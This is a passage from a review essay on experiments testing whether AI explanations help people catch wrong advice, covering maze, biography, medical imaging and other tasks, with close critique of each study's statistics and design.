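- The result rests on few cases. Only 184 of the 1,048 verdicts concerned sentences that the group without AI had got wrong, and the AI was wrong on only some of these.
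- Genc and colleagues did not report separately on sentences that people got right unaided and the AI got wrong. These are the cases in which wrong advice can lead people astray. For all sentences that people got right unaided, with correct and wrong advice together, explanations had no significant effect.

The study is also inconsistent about when explanations help. According to its abstract, they are more effective when the AI is confident, but in the published regression the effect is significant only in the half of the data where the AI's confidence was low. The regression result fits the rest of the study better, since a less confident model makes more mistakes for readers to catch.

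### Different responses to the same explanation

Group averages can hide opposite reactions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated from ultrasound images how far along a pregnancy was. Clinicians normally work this out from measurements, so judging it by eye was new to the participants. They assessed 65 images unaided, then 65 with a model's estimate, and then 65 with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with similar parts of the model's training images.

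The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The drop from 15.7 to 14.3 was not significant (p = .6). The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so most participants would have been more accurate if they had deferred to it more.

Nicolson and colleagues define over-reliance as relying on the model when one's own estimate was better, and under-reliance as not relying on it when the model's was better. This differs from counting accepted mistakes, because an estimate in days is rarely exactly right, and the model's can be wrong but still closer than the clinician's. Under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance when participants saw explanations. The share of estimates with appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

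Participants reacted very differently to the explanations. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with the model every time in both stages. Some participants' estimates became more accurate with explanations, and others' became less accurate. Those who rated the explanations more helpful afterwards tended to have improved more (r = −0.74 between the helpfulness rating and the change in error), whereas the intensive-care doctors' ratings had been uninformative.

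The explanations may not account for all of this variation. Everyone saw them in the last stage, so practice, tiredness or growing familiarity with the model could also have changed how people used it. The study also had only ten participants. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and rated every study with fewer than 20 clinicians as having at least a moderate risk of bias. Still, a swing from 49% to 98% agreement is too large to dismiss as noise, and it shows that explanations can affect some people even when their average effect is near zero.

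### Whether expertise protects people

There is some evidence that experts follow wrong advice less often than novices, but none of these studies establishes that expertise predicts who will be misled by an explanation.

In the hiring experiments, professional experience did not protect people from wrong advice. Before testing explanations, Cecil and colleagues gave unexplained advice to 240 students and, in a repeat of the same experiment, to 162 people who worked in human resources. When the advice was wrong, the students judged 57.6% of the CVs correctly and the professionals 55.9%. Without advice, both groups scored 68.2%. The professionals had three years of experience on average but did no better than the students even without advice, so they were hardly experts at this task. Wrong advice raised the error rate from about 32% to about 43%, so most of the errors would have happened without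 it.

Experience made little difference in intensive care either. Doctors' years of practice had no relation to how far their fluid doses were from the AI's (r = 0.001). More experienced doctors chose vasopressor doses slightly closer to the AI's (r = −0.086, p = .047), but experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

Other studies did find a difference between experts and non-experts. Jackson and colleagues cite two in which experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of breast imaging, a higher level of training reduced the odds of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine uncritically) by about 90%. Only 20 residents took part, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

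Experts may accept less advice of any kind. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, ten studies looked at clinicians' actions. Five found that experts agreed with the AI less often, and five found no clear relationship. A doctor who rejects more advice, good and bad, avoids some of the AI's mistakes but gets no better at telling the two apart. Familiarity with AI can also lead clinicians to accept less advice. In the antidepressant study, those who knew more about machine learning followed the recommendations less, were more confident in their choices and scored somewhat lower.

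An experiment can show whether explanations mislead novices more than experts only if it varies the explanation, includes wrong advice and recruits both groups. Gaube and colleagues did not include wrong advice. They showed chest X-rays to 106 radiologists and to 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have much less training in reading them. Arrows marking the relevant area raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = .042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = .12). Gaube and colleagues concluded that non-experts benefit more, but they did not report a test of whether the two gains differ, and the radiologists had less room to improve. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment also cannot show whether the arrows improved doctors' understanding or made them more likely to follow the AI. In the second case, the arrows would also lead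 non-radiologists to more wrong diagnoses when the AI was mistaken.

Jackson and colleagues mention another study with the reverse pattern, in which explanations of uncertain AI advice helped experts but not non-experts. Among the ten clinicians who estimated gestational age, neither age, experience, nor prior opinion of AI predicted who would do better or worse with explanations. But with ten people, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so only a very strong effect of experience would have been detectable.

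## Tests that varied the difficulty of the task

If explanations helped laypeople with radiology reports because bad reasons were easy to spot, whether an explanation helps may depend on how much work it takes to check, compared with doing the task unaided. Raees and Papangelis point out that studies of appropriate reliance often ignore task difficulty, even though people who lack expertise rely on advice more as tasks become more complex.

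Two teams have varied difficulty directly, and their results seem to conflict. One found that explanations reduced overreliance when a maze was hard to solve but not when it was easy, while the other found a reduction for biographies that were easy to classify but not for hard ones.

### The effort of checking advice

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat overreliance as a choice. People can accept the AI's advice unchecked, which takes no effort, but the advice is sometimes wrong. Or they can engage with the task by solving it themselves or checking the advice. Borrowing from behavioural economics, the researchers argue that people weigh the effort of each option against the benefit of being right, mostly without noticing.

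Vasconcelos and colleagues put the account in words, but a small calculation shows what it predicts. Suppose the advice is right with probability p, a correct answer is worth B, solving the task costs s in effort, and checking the explanation costs c. Accepting the advice unchecked earns pB on average. Without an explanation, the only way to check is to solve the task, which earns B − s. That is worthwhile if

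(1 − p)B > s.

With an explanation, people can check first and solve the task only if the advice turns out to be wrong. That earns B − c − (1 − p)s, so it is worthwhile if

(1 − p)B > c + (1 − p)s.

The left side, which is the same in both cases, is what a person gains on average by catching the AI's errors. The explanation lowers the effort on the right side by ps − c, so it helps more when the task is harder (a larger s) and less when the explanation is harder to check (a larger c).

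Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer is worth 10 cents, so catching its errors gains an average of 2 cents per maze. If a small maze takes 1 cent's worth of effort to solve, people will solve it with or without an explanation, and overreliance will be low either way. If a large maze takes 5 cents' worth, people without an explanation will accept the AI's answer unchecked. With an explanation that takes half a cent's worth of effort to check, they will check, because the total effort averages 1.5 cents' worth, including solving the mazes the AI gets wrong. If the explanation takes 4 cents' worth to check, the total rises to 5 cents' worth and they won't check it. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, catching errors gains 10 cents per maze, so people will solve even large mazes without an explanation.

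The calculation assumes that an explanation doesn't change how accurate people think the AI is. If it persuaded them that the AI was right 95% of the time, they would expect to gain only half a cent by catching its errors, and they would stop solving even the small mazes. Explanations could then increase overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues account for the effort that explanations save, but not for this kind of persuasion.

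### The maze task

Participants had to say which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored unaided in pilots. Someone who picked exits at random would agree with a wrong suggestion 25% of the time.

The main type of explanation was a line through the maze to the suggested exit. The line passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong and never when it was right, so anyone who followed it could tell whether to accept the advice. Real AI systems rarely provide such perfect evidence of their own mistakes, so the results show what explanations can do under very favourable conditions.

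The participants were crowd workers in the United States who earned $4 for about 20 minutes. They practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. In the main part, they did 30 mazes without this feedback, and the AI's suggestion was wrong on six of them. People who worked on the largest mazes did 15, with three wrong suggestions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They gave the AI no name, didn't reveal its accuracy and called its answers "suggestions". In pilots, small changes such as naming the AI or adding a progress bar had altered the results, so the main findings may depend on this set-up.

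### Easy and hard mazes

In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the suggestion alone or the suggestion with a highlighted path. Half of each group worked on small and medium mazes and the other half on large ones. An earlier version of the work, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), gives the regression coefficients. These imply the following rates for a typical participant:

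| Maze | Wrong advice accepted, no explanation | Wrong advice accepted, highlighted path | Odds of acceptance without explanation, relative to with (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| 25 × 25 | 20% | 9% | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| 50 × 50 | 67% | 27% | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |

The drop from 67% to 27% is far larger than any effect of explanations in the hiring or diagnosis experiments. Explanations also raised accuracy in the large mazes, according to an unplanned analysis. Most of the suggestions were correct, so people would probably have become less accurate if they had just grown more suspicious of all advice. The gain suggests that they got better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

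The result for small mazes is less informative. Almost nobody accepted a wrong suggestion there, so explanations had almost no overreliance to reduce. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this as a replication of earlier studies in which explanations made no difference, but people in many of those studies did accept wrong advice. They also suggest that explanations didn't help in the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues because judging a review was too easy. But people working without AI misjudged about one review in seven, so the reviews were harder than the small mazes, which every pilot participant had solved.

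Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but they couldn't confirm it. They concluded that these mazes weren't hard enough. The data don't rule out a substantial effect, though, since the best estimate is that explanations cut overreliance by half.

The experiment also leaves open how the effect changes with difficulty. The effect clearly grows in percentage points, from zero to about 10 and then 40, but part of that growth occurs because harder mazes produce more overreliance to begin with. Judging by the published intervals, the effect on the odds was about 2.3 times as large in large mazes as in medium ones, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 10. The paper doesn't report a test of that difference.

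### Explanations that were harder or easier to check

The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right, up", which participants had to trace through the maze themselves. In both medium and large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with written directions as with a highlighted path.

The third experiment made errors easier to see. In one version, the path stopped where it hit a wall. In another, it continued beyond the wall in blue. Applying the published differences to the rates for large mazes gives this comparison:

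| Explanation in large mazes | Participants | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 67% |
| Written directions | 85 | about 65% |
| Highlighted path | 85 | 27% |
| Path that stops at the wall | 16 | about 7% |
| Path that turns blue after the wall | 15 | 0% |

The account predicts this order, but the last two groups were very small. Fifteen people saw three wrong suggestions each and rejected all of them, but the true share of people who would accept at least one could still be as high as about 18%. The difference between the ordinary highlighted path and the one that stopped at the wall could also be due to chance. Vasconcelos and colleagues present this experiment as exploratory and made no predictions for it in advance.

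If the mere presence of an explanation persuaded people, long written directions should have increased overreliance even though nobody wants to trace them. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference between written directions and no explanation at any level of difficulty, and concluded that the directions didn't increase trust. Their conclusion is convincing for the large mazes, where the rates of overreliance were nearly equal. In the medium mazes, the published estimates imply that the odds of accepting wrong advice were about twice as high with written directions as with none. That difference is well within the margin of error, but the data are also compatible with a real increase.

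### Higher pay and the value of an explanation

In the fourth experiment, 114 new participants solved large mazes, half of them with highlighted paths. Each person earned an extra $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the low bonus as with the high one (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3). The paper doesn't report whether the higher bonus also made people reject more correct suggestions, so it isn't clear whether they checked more carefully or just became more sceptical.

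This experiment also repeated the comparison between highlighted paths and no explanation. The effect was larger than before. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 12 times as high without an explanation as with highlighted paths (95% interval 5.6 to 29). The researchers had registered this prediction in advance.

The fifth experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the suggestion and an explanation for fewer credits. The second amount rose or fell depending on their choices until they valued the two options about equally. People gave up about 27 credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes but only 10 in small ones. In a separate comparison on medium mazes, they gave up about 25 credits for a highlighted path and 7 for written directions.

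These results fit the prediction that an explanation is worth more when it saves more effort. But the amounts were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents, and willingness to pay doesn't show what people used the explanation for. They may have valued a clear path because it helped them check the suggestion, or just because they found it reassuring.

### Shared participants and abandoned experiments

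The sample sizes of the five experiments add up to 1,156, but Vasconcelos and colleagues report 731 participants because some people's data were used in more than one experiment. The second experiment added 170 people who saw written directions and compared them with the 170 from the first experiment who had seen highlighted paths. The third added 31 people to three existing groups of 85. Counting each person once, the total across the five experiments is 340 + 170 + 31 + 114 + 76 = 731.

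The overlap makes the results less independent than those of five separate experiments. If the 85 people who saw highlighted paths in large mazes happened to be unusually careful, that would have affected the first three experiments. The researchers also recruited the group that saw written directions separately, instead of randomly assigning people to written directions or highlighted paths. This makes the fourth experiment the most important, since it found the main effect again in 114 new people.

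Before their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The passage was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version. They stopped both experiments early because none of their predictions was close to being confirmed, and they published no estimates. They suspect that the hard version was still too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text.

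That may be right, but it makes the account hard to disprove, because whenever an explanation has no effect, one can argue that it didn't save enough effort. To prevent this, researchers would need to measure beforehand how long people take to solve the task and to check the explanation, and then predict the effect on overreliance from those times.

### Easy and hard biographies

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) reported the conflicting result in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 crowd workers to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All participants saw an AI's answer, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for or against it.

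Zhang and colleagues were interested in decisions that are hard because several answers seem plausible. A medical image, for example, can be difficult to diagnose without being any larger or more complex than other images. They measured this kind of difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified a biography without AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8,

where a is the share of people who gave the most common answer. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The 14 biographies that the AI got wrong ranged from 0.055, where 96% gave the same answer, to 0.611, where 51% did.

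Each participant classified nine of these biographies without AI and saw the other five with the AI's wrong answer. Another 14 biographies came with correct advice, so the AI's advice was right 74% of the time. Participants earned a penny for each correct answer and received no feedback.

The researchers expected explanations to make no difference on easy decisions and to increase overreliance on hard ones. Instead, explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions, and the effect shrank as difficulty rose (p = .039 for the change). Their regressions imply these rates:

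| Decisions | Biographies | Chose the AI's wrong answer without AI | With advice alone | With advice and highlights | p, highlights against advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 4% | 21% | 13% | .14 |
| Medium | 8 | 26% | 48% | 43% | .21 |
| Hard | 3 | 51% | 74% | 77% | .59 |

The evidence for this pattern is much weaker than that from the large mazes. The difference between 21% and 13% isn't significant by itself. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 340 decisions per group, and the experiment had about 107. The test of the overall trend also doesn't account for the possibility that explanations work better for some biographies than others for reasons other than difficulty. With only 14 biographies, a result of p = .039 might not hold for a new set.

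The evidence that explanations increase overreliance on the hardest decisions is even weaker. Acceptance of wrong advice was only three points higher with explanations, and participants were slightly more accurate on the same biographies, at about 20% with explanations and 18% without. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

Accepting the AI's answer on the hardest biographies was also not clearly a mistake. One describes a woman who "served as a professor of public policy at Harvard for 10 years". The AI called her a professor, but the dataset labels her a psychologist. Another describes the founder of a centre that helps children overcome learning difficulties. The AI called her a psychologist, but the dataset labels her a teacher. About half of the participants chose the same answers as the AI on the hard biographies without seeing any advice. No explanation could have shown participants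 that these answers were wrong, because the biographies suggested the same answers.

### Whether an explanation can settle the question

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld offer a way to reconcile the two results. They argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the advice. A maze is hard to solve, but a path drawn through it is easy to check. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, for which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is fast.

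Highlighted words in a biography show which words influenced the AI, but readers still have to judge whether those words point to the right profession. This requires the same knowledge as answering the question, so a reader who already knows that an elementary-school teacher isn't a professor can dismiss the AI's reasons, but one torn between "psychologist" and "professor" can't. Highlights therefore become harder to judge as a biography becomes more ambiguous, whereas the path through a maze stays almost as easy to check when the maze is larger.

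Psychologists have found a similar pattern in groups of people. When a problem has a demonstrable solution, as many puzzles do, one member who finds it can usually convince the others, provided they know enough to recognise that it is correct. Fok and Weld note that tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend have no such solution, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the AI nor the person can know.

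They also give two reasons why explanations that only show an AI's reasoning seldom expose its mistakes. An AI can be wrong for plausible reasons, so its explanation looks fine. It can also be right for bad reasons, which may lead people to reject a correct answer. The maze experiments excluded the second problem by design, but a real system might draw a faulty path to the correct exit, and a faulty path doesn't prove that no good one exists.

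To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests from earlier papers by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed. The match is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tests themselves after the results were known. It would be more convincing if people who hadn't seen the results had done the sorting. Fok and Weld also compared joint performance, which can improve without a fall in overreliance.

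The abandoned Wikipedia experiments may be a counterexample. Fok and Weld list factual questions with a highlighted answer in a trusted text among the few tasks where people can verify the answer, yet Vasconcelos and colleagues saw no large effect in that kind of task. The two accounts are compatible if an explanation has a large effect only when it both settles the question and saves a good deal of work. A highlight settles the question but saves little work when readers can find the answer by skimming.

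In the radiology experiment of Genc and colleagues, however, highlighted words helped most on the sentences that people found hard. Feature-based explanations may therefore help people catch some errors even in hard cases, provided that the reasons shown are obviously absurd.

Fok and Weld also question whether accepting wrong advice is always a fault. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. By this standard, people who were unsure about a hard biography were right to follow an AI that was correct 74% of the time.

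### An experiment that could decide the matter

The maze and biography experiments differed in task, explanation and kind of difficulty, so they can't show which difference mattered. Fok and Weld propose a variant of the maze task that could. Participants would choose which of three exits has the shortest path from the start, rather than which exit is reachable. Showing only the path to the recommended exit wouldn't let them verify the answer, because they would still have to find the other two paths. Showing the shortest paths to all three exits would let them compare the lengths directly. Fok and Weld predict that only the second explanation would help people and AI do better together than either alone.

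With one addition, the same task could also separate the two kinds of difficulty. Larger mazes would take more effort to solve, and paths of nearly equal length would make the answer less clear. If verifiability explains the conflicting results, three paths should reduce overreliance more as mazes get larger, and a single path should help little at any size. Even three paths should help less when their lengths are close, because they are harder to compare. If a single path helped as much as three, something else would have to explain the conflicting results, such as the difference between pictures and text.

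Such an experiment would need a group that gets advice without explanations, and enough wrong recommendations to measure overreliance at each level of difficulty. It should also report how often people accept correct advice, which Zhang and colleagues did not analyse. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) used a shortest-path task, but it compared full explanations with partial ones.

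### Higher stakes

The prediction about incentives failed a further test. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked people to diagnose a fictional bone disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of a set of symptoms. Participants judged 40 images alone, then judged the same 40 with an AI's advice but no explanations. The advice was correct for 28 of the images.

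One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a bonus of £1.50, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 90% and disappeared at 75%. Copying the AI would have given an accuracy of 70%, so people in the second group would have lost their whole bonus by doing so. (Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50 in the end.)

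Johnson found that the second group took longer over their decisions but accepted more wrong advice, and were no more accurate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if higher rewards make people check more carefully. The experiment had only 52 participants after eight of the 60 recruits were excluded, and the difference in overreliance was right at the threshold of statistical significance. Johnson also reports the difference in decision time as significant, with a standardized difference of 0.44, but it may not have been, because groups of 24 and 28 people normally need a difference of about 0.56.

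Johnson also reports that people under high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the published coefficients support a weaker conclusion. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI disagreed. In the high-stakes group, that relationship was close to zero.

One way to reconcile this with the maze experiments is that extra effort helps only when it can reveal the correct answer. A well-paid participant who keeps tracing a maze will eventually find the exit, but someone who keeps studying an ambiguous image may only become less sure. Johnson suggests that such people might defer to the AI to avoid responsibility for a mistake. The experiments also raised the stakes differently, since Vasconcelos and colleagues paid more for each correct answer, whereas Johnson combined a larger bonus with a stricter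 target and a frightening description of the disease. Any of these changes could have affected how people used the advice.

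## Tests that varied the kind and quality of the explanation

The verification account depends on people using the content of an explanation. If the mere presence of an explanation also persuades them, they should accept more advice even when the explanation has no useful content. Researchers have tested this with random highlights and empty reasons. They have also compared several kinds of explanation within one experiment, which avoids the differences in task and participants that make pooled comparisons across studies harder to interpret.

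### Random highlights and empty reasons

The best evidence that an explanation can persuade people without informing them comes from Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, which asked crowd workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. Each group had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw shading on the ten words that counted most, and a third saw shading on ten random words instead.

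People accepted 78.7% of recommendations with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones (p < .001 for the difference). Random highlights also raised acceptance significantly compared with advice alone. The other published figures imply a minimum for that increase. People who saw only the advice judged 61.9% of reviews correctly, and they accepted correct advice at least as often as wrong advice. Since the AI was right 87% of the time, they must have accepted at most about 66% of its recommendations, because a higher rate would have made them more accurate than they were. Random highlights therefore raised acceptance by at least seven percentage points, and real highlights by at least 12.

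Random words can't help anyone check an answer, so their effect can't have come from their content. The real highlights were more persuasive, which suggests that people took something from them, but it didn't help them much in spotting errors. The overall acceptance rate and the accuracy of 72.5% imply that people with real highlights accepted about 79% of correct recommendations and 74% of wrong ones. People with advice alone can't have accepted more than about 66% of wrong ones. Real highlights therefore raised overreliance by an estimated eight points or more, but the margin of error is about nine points because each group made only about 200 judgments on wrong advice.

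People also accepted more advice when Lai and Tan told them how accurate the AI was, even when they were falsely told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing on a question with two answers. The effect disappeared when the message added that the AI was correct "5 out of 10 times". People may not have understood what the percentage meant until then.

Empty explanations don't always persuade. The antidepressant study found no sign that the placebo explanation made clinicians follow correct advice more. The results may differ because clinicians could weigh the advice against their own knowledge, whereas people judging hotel reviews had almost nothing else to rely on.

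### Different explanations for the same advice

A small lending experiment included an explanation that was almost empty and another that was openly persuasive. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 121 crowd workers decided whether to grant 12 loans, with advice that was wrong for four of them. One group saw how much weight the AI gave to each feature, such as income or credit score. These weights described the model as a whole and were the same for every applicant, so they couldn't reveal which recommendations were wrong. Another group saw the profit or loss that the AI expected from each choice. The published accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

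| Explanation | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 62% |
| Feature weights | 82% | 62.5% |
| Expected profit or loss | 84% | 71% |

The feature weights made almost no difference. The profit forecasts may have increased overreliance, but the interval for the effect runs from a fall of about two points to a rise of about 19. The forecasts came from the same model as the advice, so they supported its mistakes too. Forecasts of a loss seemed to be the most persuasive. People followed the advice 81% of the time when they saw one, compared with 71% for the same kind of case without an explanation (p = .08 across the three groups). The paper also cites a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that compared rule-based explanations, which state the AI's reasons as if-then rules, with examples of similar cases. Both made people accept more advice,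 including wrong advice.

A larger experiment found a similar pattern for examples. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, used the two-step procedure and asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures. The AI was right about seven of the photographs, which made it about as accurate as pilot participants. A feature-based explanation highlighted parts of the photograph. An example-based one showed the two training images the AI found most similar, and a combined version highlighted parts of those images.

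| Explanation | Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | Gave up a correct answer after wrong advice | d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 11% | 1.0 | 66.9% |
| Feature-based | 33% | 16% | 0.5 | 65.5% |
| Example-based | 49% | 21% | 0.8 | 65.4% |
| Combined | 50% | 27% | 0.6 | 63.4% |

Examples seem to have made people more willing to change their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. Casolin and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw examples and found that they gave up correct answers more often than people with advice alone, by between 1 and 25 percentage points. The evidence that examples also helped people accept correct advice is weaker, because it comes from comparisons that include the feature-based group, which did worst on that measure. The researchers chose all these comparisons after collecting the data. The d′ values, calculated here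 from the group averages, are also rough, partly because Casolin and colleagues assigned a rate of 50% to anyone who had no cases of the relevant kind. Still, the results show no sign that any of the explanations improved discrimination.

A second task suggests that participants could tell from the examples what the AI had concluded, even though this didn't help them reject its mistakes. They saw only the explanation and had to guess which species the AI had suggested. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it had suggested, people guessed its answer correctly 34 percentage points more often than people who saw highlights. The method for choosing examples may have made mistakes harder to reject, because it picks the images that look most alike to the AI, so a photograph of the wrong species can look like confirmation.

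*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports the opposite result. Examples supported appropriate reliance better than feature-based explanations did, because they gave people accurate signs that a prediction was unreliable. Labels may explain the difference. Casolin and colleagues point out that the 2023 study showed labels beside its examples, while theirs did not. If the AI calls a bird a sparrow but the most similar image is labeled "finch", the viewer has a reason to doubt the advice. Participants in the 2023 study also had to think aloud, which may have made them more careful. Its comparison group had no AI, so the result doesn't show that examples work better than AI advice alone.

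Other comparisons that Casolin and colleagues cite also conflict. In one image-classification study, examples helped people identify wrong advice and highlights had no effect. In another, feature-based explanations helped people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but examples did not. Whether an explanation uses examples is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help. It seems to matter more whether the examples can contradict the recommendation.

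*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) tested a system that suggested moves in two games, with 15 people in each condition. Players who saw explanations that referred to an intermediate goal avoided more of the poor suggestions than players who saw suggestions alone. Explanations that set out a chain of causes did not work as well. Players who had seen the intermediate goals also did better later without advice, even if the system had given them poor suggestions during training. The goals may have given them something to check each move against. Groups of 15 are too small to show how large the benefit is.

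### Correct advice with incorrect explanations

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Don't be Fooled* by asking 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants judged six photographs alone, then 12 with the help assigned to their group, then another six alone. The language model GPT-4o supplied the advice and explanations. All the advice was correct, but one group's explanations described features that didn't fit the style the AI had named. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded their answers.

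| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Since the AI's advice was always correct, the accuracy of each group that received advice is also its acceptance rate. If explanations were persuasive whether or not they were correct, incorrect ones should have raised acceptance above the advice-only rate. Instead, acceptance was about two points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .29). Acceptance was clearly lower with incorrect explanations than with correct ones (p = .021), so people did respond to the content. The experiment included no wrong advice, so it couldn't measure overreliance. Spitzer and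 colleagues interpret the more frequent rejections in the group with incorrect explanations as a sign of overreliance, but rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

Spitzer and colleagues mainly studied what people had learned once the AI was gone. They argue that incorrect explanations leave people with a false idea of how to do the task, much as false information can distort someone's memory of an event, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. They base this on the final test, where people who had seen incorrect explanations scored nine points lower than people who had seen correct ones. That difference was significant only by the researchers' lenient threshold of .10 (p = .085).

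It also doesn't show that the incorrect explanations did harm, because the correct ones may have taught people something while the incorrect ones taught them nothing. The comparison with advice alone separates these possibilities, and that difference was only two points (p = .36), with an interval from about 13 points worse to nine points better. Both groups' scores fell by 22 to 23 points when the help ended.

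The descriptions give somewhat better evidence of harm. People who had seen incorrect explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the advice (p = .046). Their descriptions also scored lower than those of people who had never had AI help, but that difference was not significant. The incorrect explanations may therefore have confused people somewhat about the styles without much effect on how well they recognised them. Each person was tested on only six photographs, and the whole session took about 15 minutes.

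### Trust in the AI and responsibility for the decision

Explanations might also lead people to check an AI's advice less carefully by making the AI seem competent or partly responsible for the decision. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined both possibilities in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. After giving a first answer, participants saw the AI's recommendation, and 102 of them also saw a chart of how each feature had influenced it. The model was normally right about 98% of cars, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce clear errors. Half of its recommendations in the experiment were wrong.

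The researchers counted harmful switches, in which a person gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, in which a person gave up a wrong answer for its correct one. Participants averaged 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones, so the advice made them slightly less accurate overall. After the task, they filled in a questionnaire on how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

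Matschak and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how perceived transparency related to harmful switches. This method divides a relationship into a direct part and parts that pass through other variables. The estimates below are in standard deviations, so +0.173 means that a person one standard deviation higher in perceived transparency made 0.173 standard deviations more harmful switches.

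| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

On this account, transparency directly protects people from bad advice, but it also makes them trust the AI more and feel less responsible. These two indirect effects total +0.428 and outweigh the direct benefit. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable pattern for helpful switches.

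All the estimates in the table start from how transparent people thought the AI was, which the researchers measured but did not assign at random. People who view AI favourably might rate it as transparent and competent and also follow its advice, even if none of these caused the others. Participants also rated the AI after making their decisions, so someone who had followed it several times might have called it competent to justify having done so.

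The protective direct effect is particularly uncertain. People who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches (r = 0.14). The relationship becomes negative only after controlling for trust and assigned responsibility. Trust and perceived transparency were so closely related (r = 0.77) that few people rated the AI high on one and low on the other, and the negative estimate depends heavily on those few.

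The researchers did randomly assign who saw explanations, so comparing the two groups is a fairer test of what explanations do. The published correlation of 0.105 between having an explanation and making harmful switches implies about 1.14 harmful switches per person with explanations and 0.85 without. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.1 fewer to 0.7 more with explanations. This leans towards explanations increasing overreliance, but it is also compatible with no effect.

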